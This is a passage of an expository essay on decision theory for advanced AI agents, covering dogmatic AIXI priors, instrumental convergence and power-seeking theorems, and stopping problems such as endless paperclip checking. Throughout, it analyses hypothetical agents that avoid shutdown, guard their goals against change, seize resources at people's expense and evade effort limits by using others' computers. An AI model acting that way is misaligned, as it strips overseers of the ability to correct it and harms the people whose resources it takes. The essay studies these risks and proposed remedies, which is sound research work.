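Suppose ε is 0.1 and π is to keep pulling a lever that gives a reward of 0.2 each time. A second lever gives a reward of 1, but the agent has never tried it. Hell has weight 0.5 and the ordinary mixture has weight 0.05, so the agent thinks hell is ten times as likely if it deviates. It therefore sees a 1/11 chance that deviating is safe, and even if the safe case gave perfect reward, the expected value of deviating would be only about 0.09. The agent keeps pulling the first lever as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

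The agent's experience never weakens this belief, because both environments would produce the same percepts while it obeys. It learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately but never discovers that the other lever gives five times as much reward.

If AIXI could see for free what the second lever would do, it would look, as Good's theorem implies it should, and it would stop expecting hell. The theorem doesn't imply that AIXI should pull the lever to find out, because AIXI expects to lose an enormous amount of reward by pulling it.

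One corollary is that if the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal mixture that makes the policy's action the only optimal one after every history consistent with that policy, until the agent's life ends. Another is that with an infinite lifetime and a suitable prior, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the performance of any given computable policy in every environment.

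The results also affect a well-known measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's reward over all the environments in M using a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. With another prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a version of the measure on which that policy scores almost as well as any other.

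These theorems show that some priors are this bad, but not that most are, and some tasks are safe from dogmatic priors. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, it succeeds at predicting sequences, because threats of future punishment can't influence it. Bayesian agents that plan far enough ahead also learn to act optimally in a class of environments where they can always recover from their mistakes. But if AIXI plans further ahead in a prediction task, a dogmatic prior can make it copy a policy that gets only one bit in three right, worse than random guessing.

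### When no policy is dominated

Before 2015, AIXI had a guarantee that seemed not to depend on the prior. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of environments M, whichever universal prior it uses. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

Leike and Hutter proved that this guarantee is trivial: every policy is Pareto optimal in any class of environments that contains M.

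To see why, suppose that a rival policy does at least as well as π in every environment in the class and better in at least one. The two policies must lead to different actions after some history. The class contains an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for every policy, including one that acts at random-looking times or never acts at all.

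This is a problem for coherence arguments, which rely on agents avoiding dominated strategies. If an agent compares policies over all the environments in M, no policy is dominated, so a rule against dominated policies excludes nothing. The rule becomes useful only when something narrows the set of environments or a prior weights them. In the pizza example, paying three dollars to end up with the same pizza is easy to recognize as a mistake because everyone assumes that no hidden environment rewards swapping.

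### Finding a better prior

One reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* argues that a good prior wouldn't favor any environment strongly enough to prevent reasonable exploration. An agent with such a prior would explore as much as it should without anyone forcing it to. Forcing an agent with a bad prior to explore for a while might not be enough, because it could still hold beliefs that the exploration hadn't corrected.

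This is a good reply to the charge that agents like AIXI are bound to behave stupidly. But it requires some way to tell good priors from bad ones, and unlimited computation doesn't provide one. Leike and Hutter discuss a proposal to choose a reference machine and accept only machines that can simulate it, and be simulated by it, with short programs. This leaves open which machine should be the reference.

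The proposal also wouldn't exclude every dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run programs for the original machine. The number of extra bits the original machine needs to run programs for the dogmatic one depends on the complexity of the original machine, the policy and ε, so it can be small when all three are simple. A dogmatic prior that favors a simple policy, such as always pulling the same lever, may therefore pass the test.

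Another approach is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) showed that AIXI sometimes fails to learn to act optimally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling can reduce this problem. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an exploring agent that, unlike AIXI, an ordinary program can approximate ever more closely.

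Some exploring agents are weakly asymptotically optimal whichever universal machine defines the prior. This means that the average gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best it could get from its current position shrinks to zero. But an agent can close this gap by falling into a trap, because once nothing it does can bring much reward, it is doing as well as possible from where it is. Leike and Hutter add that one agent with this property has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

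Later work has changed other parts of AIXI but kept a prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with a much wider range of utility functions. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, it requires these functions to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change total utility only slightly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts its future rewards directly instead of modeling its environment. Its prior is over ways of predicting rewards rather than over environments.

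## Whether an agent with free resources still seeks more

Many writers on AI expect advanced agents to gather money, energy and computing power whatever their goals are, because these resources are useful for almost anything. It is less clear what an agent would do if resources were free. It might gather them endlessly because nothing discourages it, or not bother because it does not need more.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these would help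 achieve a wide range of final goals (the things an agent values for their own sake) in a wide range of situations. For example, a program whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could use more computers, and so could one whose only goal is to cure a disease. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling any urge to, as people do when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

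### Free to take or already there

Resources may be free for an agent to take, or the agent may already have an unlimited supply. If a mill gives away flour, a baker with an empty bin has good reason to collect some. A baker whose bin never runs out could also go at no cost, but would gain nothing.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares designed the model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) to show why agents take resources, but it also separates these cases. The model divides the universe into regions. Suppose there are two, a house and a field. The agent wants to light ten lamps in the house, each of which uses one unit of energy. The field contains five units, and the agent doesn't care what happens to the field.

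At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its action determines the region's next state and the resources it gets back. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. Several strategies may tie for the highest utility, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares study all of them without assuming how the agent picks one.

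Taking energy from the field costs this agent no time. It can work in both regions at once, and it loses nothing by finishing later because only the final states count. Without these assumptions, collecting resources could be a mistake even if they were free. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery.

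### When taking is allowed and when it is required

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it produces no resources beyond those the agent put in. An action preserves resources if the agent gets back at least everything it put in. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one is not null. Collecting the field's energy is a cheap lunch if the agent needs a machine to do it and gets the machine back undamaged each time. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources, as when the agent can collect the energy with no equipment.

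The term "cheap lunches" is meant to cover anything that eventually returns the resources used to make it, as solar panels do with energy. But the definition requires every step to preserve resources, so strictly, solar panels fit it only if a single step is long enough for them to return the energy used to build them.

They then prove three main results:

- **Corollary 1.** If a region that the agent doesn't care about contains a free lunch, at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.
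- **Theorem 2.** Let u be the best result the agent can get outside the region without using resources from it. Suppose a cheap lunch in the region supplies what some plan elsewhere needs, without using anything that plan has already assigned, and the plan's result is better than u. If the agent doesn't care about the region, *every* optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.
- **Theorem 3.** This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the plan beats u by more than the difference between the region's best and worst states.

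By Corollary 1, the agent can take the field's energy and still act optimally. Collecting it never leaves fewer resources for the house, so adding a free lunch to an optimal strategy gives an equally good one. By Theorem 2, the agent must take energy from the field to act optimally. If it starts with three units, it can light only three lamps without the field, so u is 3. With the field's five units it can light eight, so no strategy that takes nothing from the field is optimal.

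The mathematics is simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems will seem trivial to readers who already accept Omohundro's argument. A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* objected to calling the paper a proof of instrumental convergence. The paper proves that something like convergence happens in a toy model, and other work has to show how much the result depends on the model's details and how far it applies to reality. The commenter still expected instrumental convergence to occur in many such models.

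### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of positions, each containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns that position into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and each region has a weight that determines how much a 1 there is worth.

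Suppose region G contains 0000 and region H contains 1010. The agent starts with no energy, gives G a weight of 1 and doesn't care about H. If it leaves H alone, it can score at most 2, by burning two positions in G and using the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all of H, it gets four units of energy, turns G into 1111 and scores 4. Every optimal strategy therefore burns all of H, leaving it as XXXX. More generally, the agent burns every position in H, or all but one, whenever the other regions contain at least as many 0s as H has positions.

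If the agent cares about H only a little, with a weight of 0.1, it still burns all of H, because leaving H alone would score at most 2.2. At a weight of 2, it instead burns three positions in G and uses the energy to turn H into 1111 and the last position in G into a 1, for a score of 9. If people live in H and like it as 1010, they lose what they value in both cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect something similar in the real world because human preferences are complicated and an AI's preferences are likely to be independent of them.

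### An agent that already has enough

Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't discuss agents with unlimited resources, but their Theorem 2 has a consequence for such agents. The theorem requires a plan whose result is better than u, the best result the agent can reach outside the region. If u is already the best possible result, no plan can beat it, so the condition fails and the agent doesn't have to take anything.

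Leaving the region alone is then optimal, because the agent still gets u and doesn't care about the region. If the region contains a free lunch, taking it is also optimal by Corollary 1, so the agent may take it but doesn't have to. This is an inference from the theorem. It only requires the agent to have enough resources for its best result, so it is compatible with the model's assumption that everything is finite.

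The lamps show how the requirement disappears. Suppose collecting energy from the field is a free lunch, and compare an agent that doesn't care about the field with one that values an untouched field as much as two lit lamps:

| Energy at the start | Lamps lit without the field | Lamps lit with it | Agent that doesn't care about the field | Agent that values it at two lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
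| 3 | 3 | 8 | Takes 5 units | Takes 5 units |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | Takes 3, 4 or 5 | Takes 3, 4 or 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | Takes between 1 and 5 | Takes nothing |
| 10 or more | 10 | 10 | Takes any amount or nothing | Takes nothing |

An agent short of energy will strip a field to get more, even if it mildly values the field. Once it has enough energy, it gains nothing by taking more, so even the slightest preference for an untouched field is enough to make it leave the field alone. If collecting the energy took slight effort, that would also be enough, while a slight preference for an empty field would lead the agent to strip it.

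In the Bit Universe, too, the result that the agent burns H depends on it starting with no stored energy. If it starts with four units, it can turn G into 1111 without touching H, and what happens to H depends on how the agent breaks a tie. If it starts with six units and gives H any positive weight, it no longer needs to burn H for energy, but it will still change H to suit its goals, turning both G and H into 1111.

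Under many goals, an agent never has enough resources. One that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal, and with infinite metal it may have no best option, like the agent that can name any number. Bostrom argues that even narrow goals can create an endless demand for resources. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build defenses for the planet and computers that find better ways to run it. The benefits would shrink as it expanded, but each further step would also take less effort. Most of the effort would come at the beginning, because a single self-replicating space probe could start the colonization of much of the observable universe.

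Bostrom also considers an agent that values resources less the later it gets them. The agent still expands, because it discounts the resources needed to launch later probes at the same rate.

His argument concerns resources that are easy to take, and it is weaker for an agent that already has unlimited resources. More computers are no use to an agent that can already compute as much as it likes. More defensive equipment is no use either, although the agent may still have a reason to deploy what it has.

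### Would powerful agents leave people alone?

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that abundance gives people little reason to fear AI. In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AI systems will have the whole universe to expand into. He therefore saw no reason for violence between them and predicted that AI systems would leave Earth "and never look back".

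Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that having more energy elsewhere isn't a reason to leave Earth's energy behind. An agent can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt and strip Earth as well. To prove that it would leave Earth alone, Tipler would have to show that stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields. They think this is unlikely, because each square meter of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square meter holds around 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

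The reply succeeds if the agent can always use more energy. Even in an enormous universe, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would make more of them with Earth's resources than without. Tipler's argument is stronger if the agent can satisfy its goals completely with what it finds elsewhere. But that agent would be indifferent between stripping Earth and sparing it, so it might do either.

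Tipler also expects AI systems to have a "non-violent scientific attitude", and thinks they couldn't adapt to space without it. If they had even a weak preference for leaving people unharmed, abundance would make it decisive, as it did for the agent that mildly valued the field. But the size of the universe is no evidence that AI systems will have this preference.

### Other goals that survive abundance

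Some instrumental goals still matter to an agent with unlimited resources. It usually needs to keep operating while it has work to do, since even unlimited metal still has to be made into paperclips. Abundance can make any particular machine less important, though. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text by Omohundro, describes how a system could make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one would matter less. If copies are free, the system can make as many as it likes. Omohundro still expects each copy to want to survive, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of the other copies'.

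Keeping its goals may matter more to an agent with free resources than keeping its body. Bostrom argues that software agents could easily switch bodies or duplicate themselves, so preserving one physical object may not be important to them. But a paperclip maker with unlimited metal still has a reason to protect its goal, because if the goal changed to making staples, it would use the metal for staples instead.

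Bostrom lists some situations in which an agent might change its goals, for example to become a more trustworthy trading partner or because it wants to be the kind of agent that has certain values. It might also delete part of its utility function to save storage, if that part is unlikely ever to affect a decision. Free storage removes this last reason, so in this respect abundance makes an agent more likely to keep its goals.

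An agent can have a reason to seize resources it doesn't need if someone else could use them against it. Suppose one painter wants a wall to be blue and another wants it red. Giving both unlimited paint wouldn't settle the conflict, because each could keep painting over the other's work. Either might then try to take the other's paint, despite having no use for more. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully understands how the possible existence of other powerful agents would affect instrumental goals.

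Better technology loses much of its value when resources are free. A more efficient factory is useful because it makes more from the same materials, which doesn't matter if materials and time are unlimited. Technology is still worth having if it can do something that no amount of material could achieve without it.

### Agents with random goals

The arguments so far rely on an observer knowing roughly what the agent cares about. Gallow asks what an observer could predict about a superintelligent agent without knowing this. He treats its desires as a random sample from all possible desires, with none favored in advance. He also lets the agent care about anything, including the act of choosing itself, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent cares only about the final states of regions.

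Under these assumptions, an agent choosing between two options, such as taking resources or leaving them, is equally likely to prefer either one. Other patterns appear when there are more than two options or several choices in a row.

An agent with randomly drawn preferences tends to favor options that leave less to chance. Suppose it has three options: two lead to certain outcomes, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the agent's values for all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, it will choose the coin toss about 30% of the time and each certain option about 35% of the time. It chooses the coin toss less often because the average of two random values is less likely to be very high than a single value is.

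Random agents are also biased toward keeping their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first prize. It may care whether its desires change, so there are three outcomes: keeping its desires and getting the first prize, keeping them and getting the second, or changing them and getting the first. If the values of these outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

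By the same reasoning, an agent is biased toward having more choices later. If it sees five prizes on five successive days and can take only one, it takes the first only if that is its favorite, so it waits 80% of the time.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival or gathering resources. In his example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible future choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play, even though it has a one in six chance of dying each time it plays.

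Gallow also argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that something would be useful to an agent with the claim that the agent should pursue it. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, but it doesn't follow that they should try to become billionaires, because the time and risk may not be worth it. Removing costs eliminates much of this difference. Gallow agrees that an ability is never a disadvantage if it costs nothing, but he considers this trivial, since the same is true of free birthday candles. The agent has no reason to refuse the candles but may have no reason to fetch them either, so in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, it is permitted but not required to take them.

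Gallow adds that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that resources cost a superintelligence little already assumes something about its desires. This is a serious problem for predicting what an agent will do with "free" resources while knowing nothing about its goals. In the notation used earlier, an observer can measure how much energy an action uses, but can't know that k is zero without knowing something about what the agent wants.

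### Counting ways to be rewarded

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a well-known set of power-seeking theorems in 2021. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) explains and criticizes these theorems and those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

Turner's agent moves between states and gets a reward that depends only on the state it is in, so its actions have no cost of their own. The power of a state s is

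Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the most total reward the agent can get starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much it values later rewards. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because power should reflect only what the agent can do next, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

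Suppose each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so the power of that state is the average reward, 1/2. An agent in a corridor with two rooms can go to whichever room has the higher reward and stay there, so the power of the corridor is the average of the higher of the two rewards, 2/3.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the futures available from one state include a relabeled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards. A similar theorem shows that moving to the state with more options tends to be optimal. Since shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, it will tend to avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that put great weight on the future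 will also tend to accumulate resources, at the expense of others.

Thorstad's best objection is to the way the argument counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might do nothing but count sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the corridor leads to two rooms, then with randomly assigned rewards the best state is in Dreamland 80% of the time, so the agent will tend to enter Dreamland and give up access to the rooms.

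Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states equally, but then they could no longer count states without asking what the agent cares about. If they instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, people have an easy way to make AI harmless. The objection is convincing because the number of options depends on how finely someone divides them, as with the 1,023 ways to open a door.

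Thorstad also argues that agents can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. He has plenty of uses for money, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks the theorems give no reason to expect AI agents to care so little about these things that they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad's reply to the Bit Universe is less successful. The weight on the human region presumably comes from the designers, and he thinks they could simply make it large. This would stop the agent from stripping the region for energy. But the agent would still turn 1010 into 1111, so the designers also have to make it value the right things. Unlimited energy reduces the importance of the weight's size, but not of what the agent values.

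### What more power adds

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence against Gallow and Thorstad. He defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries over final outcomes it can bring about. He then considers agents with random utility functions, assuming only that no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable, that no range of utilities is impossible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

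A position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some extra ones. Suppose one position lets the agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another also offers C. If C is its favorite, which happens a third of the time, the agent chooses the position with C. Otherwise the positions tie and it picks a position at random. It therefore chooses the position with more power two times out of three, even though it needs C only one time out of three.

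Some increases in power appeal to almost every agent. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can give any one of them a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. With more resources, it could raise the chance of its chosen outcome to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Whichever outcome it prefers, it would do better with the extra resources, and it would even take a small risk to get them. Tarsney uses this argument to answer the charge that such results are trivial.

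Survival and free information also fit this framework. A surviving agent can usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, while a destroyed agent can't influence anything. Free information never leaves an agent with fewer options because the agent can ignore it, which is also the reasoning behind Good's theorem.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of all such agents. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. Another lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. If three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, ruling out the bad outcome guarantees a good one, while the other position gives only a 5/6 chance. If just one outcome is worth 1, raising its probability gives a 1/2 chance of getting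 it, while ruling out a bad outcome gives only 1/3. An observer who doesn't know how many outcomes the agent values can't predict which position it will prefer.

This problem matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining "absolute power", the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Almost every agent would find this attractive, unless it could already expect a very good result or seeking power had serious drawbacks. In the example with three outcomes, an agent with absolute power could raise the chance of any outcome it chose to 100%. It couldn't gain more power in Tarsney's sense, but it may still have a reason to keep what it has, because a drop in that chance to 80% would make it worse off unless it had already secured the outcome it wanted.

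An agent with infinite money may still lack absolute power, because it can fail at what it tries or face an opponent who can stop it. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, and who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, they couldn't all have that power, no matter how much pizza they could afford.

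## When to stop if continuing costs nothing

An agent with enough energy to light ten lamps doesn't need to take more energy, provided it can tell when the lamps are lit. If it can never be completely sure, and checking again is free, it may keep checking forever. An agent may also have trouble stopping when it can always get something better by stopping later.

### Counting the paperclips again

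In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that an AI system with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips would stop once it had made them, although this goal seems safer than making as many as possible. The system could always give some probability to having "merely hallucinated" the paperclips, so recounting them or building better counting equipment would have a higher expected utility than doing nothing. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on the book, describes a version with only ten paperclips and treats it as an example of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI system turns most of the available resources into infrastructure at people's expense.

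Suppose success is worth 1, and after making the paperclips the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it has made a mistake. Each check halves this chance, because the agent corrects any mistake it finds. If a check costs 0.001, the agent should stop after three:

| Checks | Chance of a mistake | Gain from the last check | Expected utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.994 |
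| 2 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.00125 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.000625 | 0.995375 |

Even a tiny cost makes the agent stop. At a cost of a millionth per check it stops after 13 checks, and at a billionth it stops after 23. If checks are free, it never has a reason to stop, because every check still makes success slightly more likely. Good's theorem implies that free evidence can't make this agent worse off.

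If the paperclips count as a success whether or not the agent is still checking them, checking forever is its best policy.

A real computer might stop because of rounding. If it stored the probability of success as a standard 64-bit number, that number would round to exactly 1 after 48 checks, and stopping would then tie with checking again. If it stored the probability of a mistake instead, it could continue for more than a thousand checks before that number rounded to zero.

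The example also assumes that every check is equally good at finding the remaining mistakes. If the agent always uses the same camera, the chance of a mistake can't fall below the chance that the camera is faulty. Another look through that camera would then be worthless, but the agent would have a reason to build a second camera, and perhaps a machine to test them both. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't depend on the agent repeating the same check.

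An agent that counted the same ten paperclips forever would be harmless if its checks used nothing that anyone else wanted. The danger comes from the agent using resources that other people want without losing anything itself.

People don't usually keep recounting their paperclips forever, partly because they have other things to do. An AI system with several goals might also stop, but only if checking interferes with its other goals. If it can make free copies of itself, one copy can keep counting while the others pursue those goals. A second goal can even give it more to check, since a system whose goals are to have ten paperclips and a genuine Vermeer can never be sure that the painting isn't a forgery.

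A commenter in the reading group's discussion argued that real projects always have limited time, energy and money, and that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a system that never stopped optimizing. This is a good reason to doubt that people would tolerate such a system for long, but they can only cut off its power if they control the supply. The argument doesn't apply to an agent with free resources.

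A deadline is a more promising way to get the agent to stop. If the goal is to have ten paperclips at noon, nothing the agent does in the afternoon can change whether it succeeded. Gallow's milk-delivering agent has no deadline, so it could spend the rest of history making sure that the milk arrived. Even with a deadline, the agent has a reason to use every free resource it can get before noon, and it might continue after noon if it suspects that its clock is fast.

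### Giving the agent a reason to stop

Designers could instead change how the agent decides. Simon's satisficing agent accepts the first option that is good enough. If it needs a 99.9% chance of success, it can stop after four checks, because the chance is then 99.94%.

But a threshold doesn't require the agent to stop. A plan to check a million times also meets it, so the agent's behavior depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. Critics of satisficing worry that this could be a plan to build a maximizer, a second machine that makes success as likely as possible. Such a machine would meet almost any threshold, and an agent good at programming might find it easy to build. Designers could forbid this, but they would need to define a maximizer precisely enough that the agent couldn't build something almost the same.

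Satisficing also loses its usual justification when searching is free. Someone who buys the first decent house they see may be doing so to avoid months of viewings, and if so, they are still weighing benefits against costs. If they could compare every house instantly and for free, it is less clear why they would settle for a worse one.

Michael Slote's *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1986) argues that a person can rationally settle for less than the best, both at a single time and over a whole life. Slote expects this to seem bizarre at first, because the philosophical tradition is united against it. But even if he is right, a moderate agent is only *allowed* to stop at good enough, while people who fear endless checking need it to stop every time.

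Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed another kind of agent in 2016, called a quantilizer. Its designers choose a fraction q and a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability, such as the probability that a person doing the job would choose it. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top q of the distribution.

Suppose a base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the highest expected utility is to cover a continent with counting machines. A maximizer always chooses this plan. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the best ten plans, so it chooses the counting machines 10% of the time. With q = 10%, it picks from the best hundred and chooses them 1% of the time. In general, a quantilizer's probability of choosing any plan is at most 1/q times that plan's probability under the base distribution,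 so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of picking a plan at random from the base distribution.

This guarantee is weak if the base distribution is itself risky, and it weakens further with repeated use. An agent that makes 100 separate choices, each with a 1% chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Designers could reduce the risk by using a larger q, but the agent would then choose worse plans on average.

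A quantilizer stops checking because most of the plans it considers involve only a few checks. If those plans come from people, this is because checking takes people time. The base distribution then reflects that limit on people's time, even when the agent's own checks are free. Quantilizing also limits how far the agent can depart from the base distribution, much as a limit on thinking kept an agent close to its prior in the model by Ortega and colleagues. The quantilizer's divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q).

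Designers can also penalize effort directly. The paperclip example shows that even a very small penalty would work if it applied to everything the agent caused. One commenter in the reading group suggested limiting the energy the agent could use or the matter it could move, and added that the limit would somehow have to include all activity under the agent's control. This is the difficult part, since an agent penalized only for its own electricity use has a reason to get someone else's computer to do the counting. Another commenter replied that Bostrom discusses very similar proposals and concludes that constraining the AI would still be extremely difficult.

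An impact penalty instead lowers the agent's score for changing the world, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Suppose that making the paperclips changes the world by 1 unit and each check changes it by 0.01 units. At a penalty rate of 0.1 per unit, the agent makes the paperclips and checks them three times. At 0.01 it checks six times, and at 1 it makes no paperclips, because the total penalty would be greater than the 0.99 it expects to gain. The designers need a rate low enough for the agent to do its job but high enough to prevent drastic checks. They also need a way to measure the changes that people care about.

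A simpler proposal in the same discussion was to tell the system to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. Its author argued that a system unable to understand this instruction couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. That is plausible, but as the reading group's summary explains, Bostrom's concern is mainly that a system may know what people meant and still pursue the goal its programmers actually gave it.

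These remedies put back different things:

| Remedy | Why the agent stops checking | What it puts back |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Later checks can't affect success | A limit on time |
| Satisficing | Its current plan is good enough | Nothing, but many plans are now acceptable |
| Quantilizing | Endless checking is rare in the base distribution | A limit on unusual choices |
| Effort or impact penalty | The next check isn't worth its price | A price |

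### A wine that always improves

The paperclip agent's best policy is to keep checking. Pollock posed a puzzle in 1983, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), in which no policy is best. A good wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Pollock asks when we should drink it.

Suppose a bottle of wine is worth t/(t + 1) if someone opens it on day t, and nothing if they never do. It is worth 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2 and 99/100 on day 99. Every day is worse than the next, so no day is best. But someone who always waits for a better day never opens the bottle, which is the worst result. Choosing a day at random doesn't help, because choosing the same way and then waiting one more day would be better.

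Discounting solves the problem by making delay costly. If each day of waiting multiplies the value by 0.9, day 3 is best:

| Day opened | Value of the wine | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.317 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

A storage fee would also work. At 0.01 per day, with no discounting, the best day is day 9.

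An agent may never stop even when continuing has a cost. The paper *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so the two good days outweigh the bad one and he accepts. Each time he finishes a day in Hell, God offers him the same deal again, and he accepts before using any of the days he has earned. After n deals, he has spent n days in Hell and earned 2n days in Heaven. But if he accepts every deal, he spends eternity in Hell.

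### When there must be a best option

If an agent has finitely many options and can compare their values, at least one must be best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares kept their model of resource gathering finite for this reason, "to avoid issues of infinite strategy spaces".

An infinite set of options needs more structure. A standard theorem guarantees a maximum if two conditions hold:

- The set of options is compact. Roughly, this means that any endless sequence of options keeps returning closer and closer to some option in the set.
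- The value of the options is continuous, so that options close to each other have similar values. It is enough that the value never suddenly drops at the end of a sequence.

The wine problem can fail either condition, depending on whether "never" is an option. If the only options are to open the bottle on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on, the set isn't compact. Plans that wait longer match never opening the bottle for more days, so they converge to "never", which isn't in the set. Adding "never" makes the set compact, but then the other condition fails, because the value gets close to 1 as the wait grows, while never opening the bottle is worth 0.

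Small changes to the problem give it a solution:

| Problem | Value as the agent stops later | Value of never stopping | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free paperclip checks | Rises toward 1 | 1 | Never stop checking |
| Ever-improving wine | Rises toward 1 | 0 | None |
| Wine with discounting | Rises until day 3, then falls toward 0 | 0 | Open it on day 3 |
| Wine that vanishes after day 100 | Rises to 100/101 | 0 | Open it on day 100 |

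Discounting works because opening the wine very late is worth almost nothing and never opening it is worth nothing, so the value doesn't drop suddenly between the two. Some versions of AIXI require continuous utility functions for the same reason. The deadline works because it leaves finitely many days to choose from.

The paperclip agent's place in the table depends on its owner being able to use the paperclips while the agent checks them. If the owner has to wait for the agent to finish, checking forever is worth nothing, and the agent has the same problem as the wine drinker.

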